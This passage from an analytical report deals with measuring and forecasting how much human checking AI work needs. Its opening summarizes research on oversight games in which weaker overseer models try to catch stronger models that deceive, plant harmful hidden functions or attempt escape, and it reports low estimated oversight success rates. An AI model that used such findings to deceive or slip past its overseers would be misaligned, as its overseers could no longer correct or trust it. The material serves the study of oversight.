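where E_G is the overseer's score and E_H is the score of the AI it oversees. With equal scores, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 200 points behind, it wins 24% of the time, and if it is 400 points behind, 9%.

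Each of these scores measures skill at one game. Engels and colleagues compared them with a general ability score from a public ranking of chatbots and found that the relation differed from game to game. As models' general ability rose, their skill at planting a harmful function improved faster than their skill at finding one. In debate, judges improved with general ability, while debaters' success stayed about the same.

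They used these relations to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points ahead in general ability. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only about half the time. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the hidden-function game and 9.4% in the escape game, and these rates fall as the gap grows. The rate for debate was 51.7%, close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

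The 10% figure doesn't estimate the chance that an AI assistant will catch a careless mistake. The games used models from 2025 or earlier, with instructions to deceive, and did not measure anyone's checking time. But in ordinary work, too, the quality of a check probably depends on both the AI doing the work and the AI checking it. If an organisation upgrades the AI that writes its reports and keeps the old one to check them, the check can get worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported for the UK AI Security Institute in December that frontier AI systems are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

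### Measuring with the tools in use

An overseer who wants a checking time for planning should therefore measure it with the AI help her reviewers actually use. The measured time should start when the reviewer opens the output and include reading the AI's summary, dismissing its false alarms and reading any tests it wrote. To find out what the help contributes, she can randomly assign drafts to be reviewed with or without it. If reviewers choose when to use it, they may use it mostly on the drafts that would have taken longest anyway.

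She should record missed errors for the same drafts. She could plant known errors in some of them or have somebody thoroughly audit a random sample afterwards. Planted errors take less work to count but may be easier to find than natural ones, especially if the AI that helps with checking also invented them. Either way, she needs far more cases than most of these studies had. She would need about 200 defective drafts in each group to distinguish reliably between reviewers who miss 20% of errors and reviewers who miss 10%. The comparison of interfaces by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24.

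Together, the two measurements give the assistance's break-even defect cost, which shows whether the minutes it saves are worth any extra escaped defects. If escaped defects don't increase, any net time saving is worthwhile.

She should record the name and version of both the AI that produced the drafts and the one that helped check them, and repeat the measurement when either changes. She can find out whether the checking tool has improved by running some of the old planted drafts through the new one. To find out whether errors have become harder to find, she needs new drafts from the AI now doing the work.

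## Choosing a measure of verification cost

To forecast what checking will cost, an overseer first has to decide what to record. Fulcrum, a group that works on AI evaluation, discusses a similar choice in *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*. It wants to forecast what AI will be able to do, and it looks for measures with four properties:

1. Measurable: people can measure or estimate it for a task before any AI can do that task.
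2. Interpretable: people can guess its rough value for work that nobody has measured.
3. Stable: progress on it follows a trend steady enough to extend.
4. Sufficient: nothing else about the task would improve the prediction much.

Fulcrum is predicting difficulty, so an overseer who borrows the list has to replace difficulty with verification cost. She also needs a fifth property, which is that the measure reflects the money, working hours and delay that checking involves. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes between having too small a budget for enough checks and getting the results too late. If an AI agent has to wait for approval before every risky action, even a cheap check can hold up the work for days.

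These requirements conflict. Nobody can time a check of an AI's work until the AI has produced something worth checking, so the figures closest to what is really spent on checking come last. The time a person takes to do the task is available earlier, but it fails the fifth requirement, and Fulcrum notes that it is getting harder to collect. People are reluctant to do long software tasks without AI, and for MirrorCode, a set of such tasks, no human times could be collected at all.

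### Two tasks at 100 dollars an hour

Suppose a person's time costs $100 an hour (an invented figure). Task A is to convert a large archive of records to a new format, and Task B is to write a short opinion piece full of factual claims. A comparison program does most of the checking for Task A, but a person has to trace each claim in Task B to a source.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Doing time | 8 hours | 1 hour |
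| Checking time | 10 minutes | 3 hours |
| AI use | $20 | $5 |
| Checking ratio | 0.02 | 3 |
| Cost of AI use and checking | $37 | $305 |
| Cost of a person doing the task | $800 | $100 |

Task A is eight times as long as Task B but costs the overseer about an eighth as much. It remains cheaper at any wage above about $5.30 an hour. Even if every output for Task B were acceptable, the AI would have to fail at Task A about 88% of the time before an acceptable output cost as much for Task A as for Task B.

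Whether to delegate Task B is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether a person's version would also need fact-checking. The AI's version costs three times as much as an unchecked piece written by a person. If the person's version needed the same three hours of fact-checking, it would cost $400 and the AI's would be cheaper.

### The checking ratio

The checking ratio requires doing and checking times for the same tasks. Nobody seems to have proposed it as a standard measure, but Patwardhan and colleagues published both times, and Lijo divided one by the other to find the limit on GPT-5's speed-up. An overseer can use the ratio without knowing anybody's salary, and most people can guess whether work takes a tenth or a half as long to check as to do.

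The ratio of checking time to doing time depends on how it is averaged across tasks. For Tasks A and B together, 190 minutes of checking divided by 540 minutes of doing gives 0.35. The average of the two separate ratios is 1.51, and their geometric mean is 0.25. Lijo describes the same problem with claims about time saved, where one average can show that a tool saves time while another average of the same data shows that it doesn't. Lijo recommends dividing one total by the other, which is also the right method for budgeting checking time. Multiplying the nine hours of doing time by 0.35 gives the correct checking time of a little over three hours, while multiplying by 1.51 gives more than 13 hours.

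Even the right average can change without any task becoming easier or harder to check. If next year's work has ten tasks like A for every one like B, the ratio falls from 0.35 to 0.06, which an overseer could easily mistake for progress.

A task also has no single ratio of checking time to doing time. Celik and Al-Hashimi write that the time needed to evaluate an AI's contribution depends on how novel it is, what evidence is available, how expert the reader is and what would follow from relying on it. They warn against treating the gap between producing and evaluating as fixed. A ratio measured on a draft for internal discussion would be far too low if the same draft were going to be filed in court. The ratio also depends on doing time, so it becomes less reliable as tasks get longer and researchers replace measured human times with guesses.

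### A horizon fitted on checking time

METR could in principle fit its curve to how long tasks take to check instead of how long they take to do. The 50% point would then be a *checking horizon*, the checking time at which the AI succeeds half the time. Nobody appears to have published such a series. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers the nearest thing, a theoretical model that gives each task one cost to automate and another to verify, and compares the cost to verify with a budget. In that model, faster feedback makes more tasks feasible to verify, and liability and insurance rules change the budget.

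Fitting a checking horizon would require the same kinds of data that Nguyen and Fithian used for the time people take to do tasks, including a wide range of tasks, human times, records of AI success and some tasks held back to test the fit. They advise reading any horizon alongside plots that show whether the curve fits the data, especially as people propose new benchmarks of this type. Such plots matter more for checking time, because there is less reason to expect a smooth curve. AI may succeed on most work that takes an hour to check in one field and on almost none in another. If success doesn't fall steadily as checking time rises, the checking time at which AI succeeds 50% of the time means very little.

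Researchers also have to choose which outputs to use when timing checks, since a good attempt can take much longer to check than a hopeless one. They could avoid this problem by timing how long it takes to check correct solutions written by people. This would also produce figures before any AI could do the task, but people's work may be quicker to follow than an AI's.

My main objection would be to the name, if anybody publishes one: a checking horizon isn't a cost.

 

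If a time horizon measured in checking time rose from 30 minutes to an hour, AI would be succeeding at work that takes longer to check. That is progress for the developer but means more work for the reviewer. A version with a fixed checking budget might be more useful to an overseer. It would give the length of task at which half the outputs are right and a person can also confirm them within, say, 30 minutes. Suppose the illustrative AI, with its eight-hour time horizon and slope of 0.6, does tasks that typically take a quarter as long to check as to do. Suppose also that tasks vary around this ratio by a factor of three, and that success and checking time are otherwise unrelated. The AI's horizon would then be just under an hour and a half with a 30-minute checking budget, and about 3.7 hours with a two-hour budget.

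### Cost per accepted output

The GDPval calculation for an expert who keeps asking until an output is good enough also works in money. An accepted output then costs

(a + w·v) / p

The formula extends an earlier one that left out checking. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divided the price of an attempt by the chance that it is correct. Patwardhan and colleagues added the reviewer's time, and their published figures imply that GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task and the expert's check cost $86. At a win rate of 39%, an accepted output costs about $222, of which $2 pays for the AI. Paying a person to do the task costs $361.

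*HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) is a benchmark built around this kind of cost. Seven AI models each made ten attempts at 100 image edits for marketing and design, such as adding a handle to a mug, and five people voted on whether each attempt passed. The benchmark counts checking as 20 seconds per image at $50 an hour, or about 28 cents, and assumes that a user gives up after four attempts. With checking and failed attempts included, Seedream 4.0 cost $1.42 per successful edit at three cents an image, while Riverflow 2 cost 66 cents per success at 15 cents an image.

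The cost of checking explains the reversal. If checking were free, the published figures would put Seedream at 14 cents per success and Riverflow at 23 cents. Riverflow becomes cheaper once a check takes more than about two seconds. The 20-second figure is an assumption, and nobody reports timing the raters. Chan and Allen work for Sourceful, the company behind Riverflow.

Dividing by an average acceptance rate can underestimate the cost of a success when failures are concentrated in certain tasks. In the same data, Seedream passed on 35.6% of attempts, so this simple formula predicts 2.8 attempts per success. The benchmark's figures give 4.6, because some edits failed on all four attempts, so the formula's estimate is about 40% too low. If an AI never succeeds at a task, the formula gives an infinite cost. Erol and colleagues handle this by using the cost of the AI or a human expert, whichever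 is cheaper.

A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes the reviewer catches every failure. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes the case where she misses some. If s is the chance that she accepts an attempt, and b is the chance that an attempt is wrong and she accepts it, then the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is b/s. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI is right 60% of the time and costs $5 per attempt, and the reviewer costs $100 an hour. A 30-minute check that makes no mistakes gives a cost of $92 per accepted output. A ten-minute check that passes all the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones lowers the cost to $26, but 29% of the accepted outputs are now wrong. If each wrong output later costs $1,000 to fix, the cost per accepted output, including fixes, is about $310.

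Any report of this measure should therefore include the rate of escaped defects. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) records whether an employee accepted a piece of work separately from whether an outside evaluator found it correct. Its employees are simulated by language models, so its results aren't evidence about people, but the same records can be kept for human reviewers. An overseer can then compare the saving with the break-even defect cost.

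Many reviewers repair a faulty output instead of asking for another. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software written with AI agents, accounts for this by adding two human costs, review and rework. Review cost is the number of checks times the time per check times the wage. Rework cost is the chance of rejection times the repair time times the wage. The model has no separate entry for the time people spend planning. Omissions like this can change which system looks cheapest, so *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends that any reported cost per successful document come with a statement of what it includes.

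### Combined human and AI cost

Fulcrum suggests replacing time horizons as the headline measure with a task's total cost in human labour and AI use. People do the task with whatever AI tools they like, and the researcher adds their wages to the cost of the AI. This avoids having to find people who will work for weeks without AI. The measure also works for tasks that several people share, and it values an expert's hour more than a junior's. Because people and AI can together finish work that AI can't yet do alone, it is available earlier than cost per accepted output.

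An overseer can't tell from a single total how much of the cost came from checking. For example, $300 of human labour could be three hours of fact-checking or three hours of explaining to the AI what to write. The $37 and $305 in the illustration cover only AI use and checking, the part of Fulcrum's measure that an overseer would want to see separately.

AI prices also fall. Erol and colleagues found that the lowest cost of a correct answer to hard quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. If AI use became ten times cheaper, the cost of Task A would fall from $37 to $19 and the cost of Task B from $305 to $300.50, even though neither task would be any easier to check.

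Fulcrum acknowledges this problem and considers adjusting for price, but people also change how they divide work with AI as it improves, and no price index covers that. Its solution is to keep dated sets of tasks, such as one for the second quarter of 2026 and another for the first quarter of 2027, and store their costs separately. Lijo goes further and keeps minutes and dollars in separate columns because the exchange rate between them depends on the workplace. This is safer for an overseer, who can combine the columns later but can't split a published total.

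### A portfolio of task attributes

Fulcrum also proposes recording several attributes of each task and finding out which of them predict difficulty. Its starting list has eight:

- human completion time
- completion time for a person working with AI
- human cost, adjusted for salary
- combined human and AI cost
- the labour cost of putting the solution into practice
- how long a similar task takes in the real world from start to finish
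- what somebody would pay for a solution
- how much information people gave the AI when they did the task together

The eight do not include checking time, so an overseer would have to add it, along with attributes that might predict it. The four that Celik and Al-Hashimi name are a reasonable start. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), Liang suggests scoring tasks separately for novelty and for how far a program can check the result. A standard report scores low on both, so most of the human effort goes into review. A new algorithm with a good test suite scores high on both, and the effort goes into deciding what the algorithm should do. In Liang's model, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the work unless the work is routine and a program can check it. This is an assumption about the checking elasticity that nobody has tested.

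A portfolio has the best chance of being sufficient. If its predictions are consistently too low for, say, work with confidential sources, the overseer also learns which attribute to add next. But Fulcrum concedes that a forecast built on many attributes is likely to be less robust. It is also harder to interpret, because people have a rough sense of how long jobs take but no intuition for a job described by eight numbers.

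### How the candidates compare

The entries below are judgements. Only doing time has a long enough record for anybody to have tested its trend.

| Measure | Measurable before AI can do the task | Interpretable | Stable trend | Sufficient | Reflects what an overseer spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing time | Yes, but harder for long tasks | Yes | Yes, for AI success | Probably not | No |
| Checking ratio | Only from human-made work | Yes | Shifts with the mix of tasks | No | Hours only |
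| Checking horizon | Only from human-made work | Fairly | Unknown | Unknown | Indirectly |
| Cost per accepted output | No | Yes | Moves with AI prices where checks are short | Measures the cost itself | Yes, if few defects escape |
| Combined human and AI cost | Yes, once people can do it with AI | Yes | Moves with AI prices | Unknown | Yes, mixed with other work |
| Portfolio of attributes | Mostly | No | Unknown | Best chance | Only if it includes checking time |

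Cost per accepted output is the best measure for work that AI already does, provided the overseer also reports escaped defects and keeps the reviewer's minutes separate from the AI bill. She can't use it for work that AI can't do yet, so there she needs attributes she can know in advance. A few well-chosen ones will probably serve her better than all eight. None of these measures accounts for delay, so she should also record how long each result took to arrive.

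### Collecting the data

The overseer should draw her tasks at random from a record of work that people needed done, before anyone asks how to mark it. The sample is no longer random if tasks are later dropped because nobody can agree on a standard for marking them. If she keeps a list of exclusions, it will show a larger share of long tasks dropped than short ones. Benchmarks have good reasons to choose tasks differently. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 software tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and programs or AI agents mark all of them. Thirteen involve cloning or reproducing existing software or products, so the marker can compare the result with the original. Used as a sample of long projects in general, the 20 tasks would make long work look easier to check than it usually is.

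Different people should do and check each task, and they should be assigned at random. If senior staff do all the checking and juniors do all the tasks, the ratio will partly measure seniority. The overseer can test for this by having some people do both jobs on different tasks and seeing whether their ratio differs from everyone else's. A recorded time can also leave out the checking entirely. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) tested a system that turns requests from factory operators into simulated production plans. The researchers played the operators and later judged the records themselves. The average time from request to final record was 608 seconds. That figure was enough for testing the software, but it can't be used as a checking time because it leaves out the reading and judging that followed.

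Each person will contribute many timings, and one person's timings will resemble each other. In a simulation by Lijo with 16 workers and 15 tasks each, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 88% of the time when the analysis treated tasks as independent. If leaving out one person changes the result a lot, that is a warning sign.

The overseer should also plant known errors, though some kinds are much easier to spot than others. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, which left a duplicate in the brief, and between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. This gap suggests that the overall detection rate reflects the choice of errors more than the reviewers' ability. Something that looks like an error may also be harmless. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers on plausible but faulty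 code, had to correct some of its labels for which code was wrong. If several good reviewers disagree with a label, somebody should recheck it.

Planting errors takes work, too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into real scientific papers and reported that the AI reviewers that charge by use cost between 34 cents and $2.41 per paper. Those figures exclude the cost of inserting the errors and judging every review. In a workplace, somebody also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before the work goes out.

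Planted errors can't show which defects reviewers miss in ordinary work, so an auditor should also examine a sample of accepted outputs without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them. Lijo points out that an auditor who misses the same share of defects in both kinds of work will make the difference between them look smaller, but can't create one. An auditor who is better at spotting typical AI mistakes can make the two look different when they aren't. Having two auditors work separately on the same sample gives a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. If one finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the usual estimate is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30 defects, of which they have found 25. If they tend to miss the same defects, the true number is higher. Auditing some rejected outputs would also show how often reviewers reject good work.

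An overseer who checks work with an AI tool should record the prompt, settings, model version and bill as well as the tool's name. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found that replacing a bare prompt with structured instructions, with the same model and tools, raised the cost per paper about fivefold and the time about sixfold. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 270 reviews cost $23.30 with Claude Opus, $8.77 with Sonnet and $1.23 with Haiku, excluding the rented computers, whose cost nobody recorded separately for the study. An unrecorded change in the tools may still show up as a sudden drop in checking time on old outputs as well as new ones.

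Once she has the data, she will want to pick out the kinds of work that are easiest to supervise, but some will look good by luck. Lijo shows how large this effect can be by simulating tasks that an AI has an 80% chance of getting right. After ten drafts of each task, about 38% of the tasks had at least nine successes, and the success rate in that group appeared to be 93%. Choosing the tasks using half the drafts and measuring them on the other half brought the rate back to 80%.

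## Forecasting how much human checking AI work will need

A manager who has measured her team's checking ratio can estimate how many hours of checking it will need next year:

checking demand = V × r × s

The hours of checking needed are V × r × s, where V is the volume of AI work, measured in the hours people would have needed to do it, r is the checking ratio, and s is the share of the work that somebody checks. As an invented example, if a team delegates 1,000 hours of work a month, has a checking ratio of 0.25 and checks half the work, it needs 125 hours of checking a month, which is most of one full-time job. This doesn't include repair time.

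The share s has to be a share of hours, not of outputs. If an AI does 90 one-hour tasks and ten 20-hour tasks and people check only the long ones, they check 10% of the outputs but 69% of the hours.

### When tasks get ten times longer

With a doubling every 3.6 months, the length of the longest tasks AI can manage grows about tenfold in a year. If the tasks a company delegates lengthened at the same rate, its checking time per task would rise by a factor of 10^e, where e is the checking elasticity, and its checking time per hour of work replaced would change by a factor of 10^(e − 1). The table combines these factors with two illustrative rates of growth in volume.

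| Checking elasticity | Checking time per task | Checking time per hour of work replaced | Total demand if volume triples | Total demand if volume grows 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 0.1× | 0.3× | 3× |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× | 0.95× | 9.5× |
| 1 | 10× | Unchanged | 3× | 30× |

To cancel the saving per hour, volume has to grow 3.2-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and tenfold at an elasticity of zero. Volume grows tenfold if the company delegates the same number of tasks as before and each is ten times longer. Total demand for checking falls only if the number of tasks shrinks by a larger factor than the checking time per task grows.

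The number of tasks may well not shrink, because short tasks will remain when AI learns to do long ones. Suppose an office has 400 one-hour tasks and 40 ten-hour tasks a month, and a one-hour task takes 15 minutes to check. This year AI can do only the short tasks, which need 100 hours of checking. Next year it can do both kinds. With an elasticity of 0.5, each long task takes 47 minutes to check, so the office needs about 132 hours of checking, a third more than before, even though the average checking ratio has fallen from 0.25 to 0.16. Even with an elasticity of zero, it would need 110 hours.

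A forecaster who knows only how fast tasks are getting longer therefore can't tell whether demand for checking will rise or fall. She also needs the elasticity and the growth in volume, and errors in the elasticity compound over time. GDPval's 220 tasks might be enough to estimate the elasticity to within about 0.13. If task length grows tenfold each year, the forecast could then be off by a factor of up to 1.35 after one year and up to 1.8 after two.

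Growth in task length could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of TH1.1, predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. If the doubling time returned to the 207 days found in METR's original study, tasks would become about 3.4 times as long in a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, checking time per hour of work would then fall to 54% of its level a year earlier, instead of 32%.

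### Checking long work in stages

All of this assumes one check at the end, but few people would let an AI do a month's worth of work before looking at it. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) model work that an AI produces in stages while a person reviews it at some of them. Between reviews, the AI's work drifts further from what the person wants. Each review also takes more effort than the last, because there is more to inspect. Under these assumptions, the gaps between reviews never shrink in the best schedule, so the person usually checks more often at the start than later. Luo and Ding report that experiments on writing literature reviews and building web pages support the principle.

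The schedule of checks can change the checking elasticity a great deal. Suppose a reviewer rereads everything at each check and needs two minutes for every hour of work. If she checks after every hour, an eight-hour task takes her 72 minutes and a 16-hour task takes 272, nearly four times as long. If she checks after one, two, four, eight and 16 hours, the same two tasks take 30 and 62 minutes, so checking time only about doubles. However, this schedule leaves longer stretches in which the AI can go wrong unnoticed. A reviewer who needs to read only the new part has much less reason to space out her checks, since later ones needn't take longer.

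### Estimating the volume of work

Although volume is the easiest of the three quantities to define, it may be the hardest to measure, because nobody times a person doing work that an AI has already done. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day of work its human researchers do.

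That ratio limits how much the researchers can check. If AI does k hours of work for each hour the researchers have, r × s can't exceed 1/k, even if they spend all their time checking. When k is three, the limit is 0.33. If r is 0.27, as in GDPval, checking everything would take 81% of the researchers' time. If k rose to ten and r stayed the same, they would have to leave at least 63% of the work unchecked. GDPval covers office work, so these figures illustrate the constraint and don't describe OpenAI.

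Other measures of volume need converting into hours first. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him. Padded code adds little to the work done, but it can still add to the checking, because somebody may have to read it.

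Spending on AI is a worse guide to how much human checking will be needed. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Even if the amount of finished work stayed the same, that figure would rise if the agents failed more often and had to start again, and fall if prices dropped.

### A model of what people can afford to check

The demand formula takes the share of checked work as given. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu offer an explanation of why people check some AI work and not the rest. They give every task two costs:

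cost to automate = H / (K × A)

cost to verify = w × t / S

H is the task's complexity, K is computing power and A is the available public and private knowledge. In the second formula, t is the time it takes to find out whether an output was right, S is the checker's experience and w is the checker's wage. Finding out takes milliseconds for some errors a compiler catches, but may take years for a venture capital investment.

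Experience shortens the check but raises the wage. If a checker with twice the experience charges three times as much, verification costs 50% more.

A company automates a task if the cost to automate is below what a person would charge. It can afford to verify the result if the cost to verify is below its verification budget, B, which is the most it would pay for assurance or the value of the task itself. These two tests sort tasks into four groups, shown here for 100 imaginary tasks:

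| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | 30 | 30 |
| Expensive to automate | 20 | 20 |

The model's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. Here it is 60% minus 50%, or ten points. This number can mislead an overseer, who would do better to count the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. There are 30 of these. The gap is smaller because it subtracts the 20 tasks in the bottom left cell, which people can afford to verify but AI cannot yet do cheaply. If AI became cheap enough to do those 20 tasks, the gap would triple to 30 points, but the number of automated tasks that nobody can afford to verify would still be 30.

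Catalini, Hui and Wu conclude that the gap will keep widening and that human checking will become the main limit on economic growth. Much of this rests on their assumption that more computing power lowers the cost to automate work but not the cost to verify it. If AI tools also cut the cost of checking, as they did for the law students reviewing debt cases, the outcome depends on which cost falls faster. Catalini, Hui and Wu respond that AI checkers share the blind spots of the AIs they check. There is decent evidence for shared errors, but it doesn't establish that the cost to verify will stay the same.

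The model's finding that people become the bottleneck also follows partly from how it defines verification. Once a program can perform a check, such as running a unit test, the model treats that check as ordinary production. Verification therefore includes only the checks that still need people.

In the model, unverified AI work also adds nothing to output, uses up resources and adds risk. That may be about right when errors are common and have serious consequences, but it is wrong for Lijo's AI with an error rate of 0.5%, whose drafts were worth using unchecked.

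The cost to verify doesn't translate into hours of checking either. The formula includes the whole period in which an error could go undetected, so a 20-minute check on a three-year investment gets a very high value. This captures the delay that a checking ratio leaves out, but a manager can't use it to decide how many reviewers to hire. The budget is the part of the model she can use most directly. If two kinds of work have the same checking ratio, the one with less at stake will probably get less checking, and a forecast that applies one value of s to both will be wrong.

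### How often people still take part

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end speedup in AI research and development, and concludes that humans remain involved even as AI takes over some parts of the work.

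This is compatible with AI writing most of the code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-written share of Google's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, and that human developers review this code.

Using 88% as s in the demand formula would be a mistake. A developer can steer an agent with two sentences of instructions and never read the result, or carefully review a change that the agent made without any steering. The percentage also doesn't measure how long anyone spent.

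A high rate of human involvement is also hard to sustain when output grows. If a company made eight times as many code changes and wanted people to take part in no more of them than before, the rate would have to fall from 88% to 11%. Even if it fell to 50%, which would look like rapid automation, people would be working on more than four times as many changes as before.

Figures for work done "without human help" can leave out human checking. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without such help, but somebody may still have checked every result.

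People have so far kept the decisions that are hardest to check. In its September account of its own research, OpenAI says that people set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, also says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If agents take over more of the routine work, people will probably spend their time on harder judgements, on average, than they do now.

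### Why skipped checks hide the need

Agents often ask permission before a single action, such as deleting a file. The log records an approval whether the person read the request or clicked through a hundred in a row. If they have set the software to approve everything, there may be no human decision to record.

Code review gives some idea of how large the effect can be. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests in early 2025. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and people reviewed about 211 of them. At the old rate, they would have reviewed 276. A forecaster who used the company's review records would conclude that demand had risen 2.4-fold and miss the 65 additional reviews that people would have done at the old rate.

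Recorded hours can also understate the need for checking when reviewers run out of time. If a team's reviewers have 500 hours a month and the work that needs checking grows from 450 hours to 900, recorded hours will rise only from 450 to 500. The manager will see an 11% increase although the need has doubled, and she may conclude that her staffing is about right.

Some of the missing 65 reviews may have been unnecessary, since the old 89% may have included many trivial changes. But the error rate and the damage a defect would do don't fall just because reviewers are busy. A forecaster should therefore use audits of error rates and stakes to estimate the share of changes that ought to be checked, and keep that estimate separate from the share that people do check.

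Skipping checks can also create other kinds of work later. Google Cloud (2025) concluded from a survey of software developers that making more changes leads to instability unless a team has strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. Teams record the hours they spend on the resulting failures as maintenance or support. This may not be inevitable, since He and colleagues saw no sudden drop in quality.

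Kwa's calculation about Anthropic is a small example of the accounting problem. He notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did. A record of human checking would show zero hours for the calculation, but that figure doesn't measure how much checking the calculation needs before somebody bases a decision on it.

### Hard-to-check work in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters who use time horizons to predict when AI will reach some level of ability also have to decide how to account for work that is hard to check. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried two ways of doing this as they estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

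In one approach, they extended METR's trend until it reached the time horizon such a system would need. Lifland's central estimate of that horizon was six months on real work but ten years on an extended version of METR's task suite. The longer horizon allows for benchmark tasks being easier than real tasks of the same length, but it also reflects whose working time METR measures, so it isn't purely an adjustment for checking. The factor of 20 between the two estimates is about 4.3 doublings, which adds 19 months to the forecast at the 4.5-month doubling time they assumed, or 16 months at the current 3.6-month doubling time.

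Their other approach treats the difficulty separately. It starts from the date when AI reaches top human scores on RE-Bench, METR's machine-learning research problems, and adds time for each remaining gap between those problems and a real job. One gap is "feedback loops". To cross it, an AI must do the same projects without the unit tests and with only a vague description of what to deliver. The estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, were:

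| Forecaster | Median for the feedback gap | 80% interval | Share of all the gaps' medians added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6 months | 0.8 to 45 | 14% |
| Jurkovic | 3 months | 0.5 to 18 | 9% |
| FutureSearch forecasters | 18.3 months | 1.7 to 58 | 25% |

Lifland and Jurkovic based their estimates on a comparison within RE-Bench. An AI can score better there by making several attempts and keeping the best one, which is possible only because a program scores each attempt. The drop in performance without this method gives a rough idea of how much the AI depends on feedback. But even without scores to choose between attempts, the AI still has a clearly defined problem, which a vague request would not give it.

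The main reason for a separate adjustment is that the trend comes mostly from tasks a program can grade. If Greenblatt is right that horizons are about 20 times longer on software work that AI can easily test, the mix of tasks matters a lot. Claims about the speed of AI research are often limited in the same way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR's finding of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge how far the finding extends beyond those tasks.

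One argument against a separate adjustment for feedback is that it may count some of the difficulty twice. Long tasks tend to be vaguer and have slower feedback than short ones, so a trend in task length may already include some of that difficulty. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for similar overlap when they estimated the gap for handling several projects at once at only one or two months, because other gaps already covered much of it. The feedback estimates are also so wide that the adjustment adds more uncertainty than information. Leaving it out is still a guess, though, because it assumes the gap is zero.

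Forecasters may also attribute an AI weakness to the difficulty of checking the work when it has another cause. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents could measure performance gains by running experiments, so they seem to have lacked good ideas more than feedback. An adjustment for hard-to-check work would not account for that.

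Whether the adjustment should be a fixed delay depends on how fast horizons grow on hard-to-check work. If those horizons are 20 times shorter but double just as often, that work stays about 16 months behind. If they take twice as long to double, the gap grows from 20-fold to 63-fold within a year, and the delay keeps getting longer. Horizons on computer use were shorter than on software but growing about as fast, which favours the fixed delay. For work that depends on judgement, METR's researchers don't yet have a reliable trend.

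People forecasting the demand for checking have a stronger reason than people forecasting AI ability to separate work that has a ready-made test from work that doesn't. When AI crosses the feedback gap, it can do work that has no ready-made test, and somebody then has to check that work by hand. The gap may appear only as a delay in a forecast of AI ability, but crossing it can cause a surge in checking.

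Averages can conceal this, as an invented example shows. A company delegates 900 hours of well-specified work with a checking ratio of 0.1 and 100 hours of judgement work with a ratio of 1. Checking everything takes 190 hours. A year later, both volumes have grown fivefold. The well-specified tasks are ten times longer and have an elasticity of 0.5, so their ratio has fallen to 0.032, while the ratio for judgement work hasn't changed. Checking now takes about 642 hours. The company's overall ratio has fallen from 0.19 to 0.13, but it needs more than three times as many hours of checking, and 78% of those hours go to judgement work, which is still only a tenth of the work delegated.
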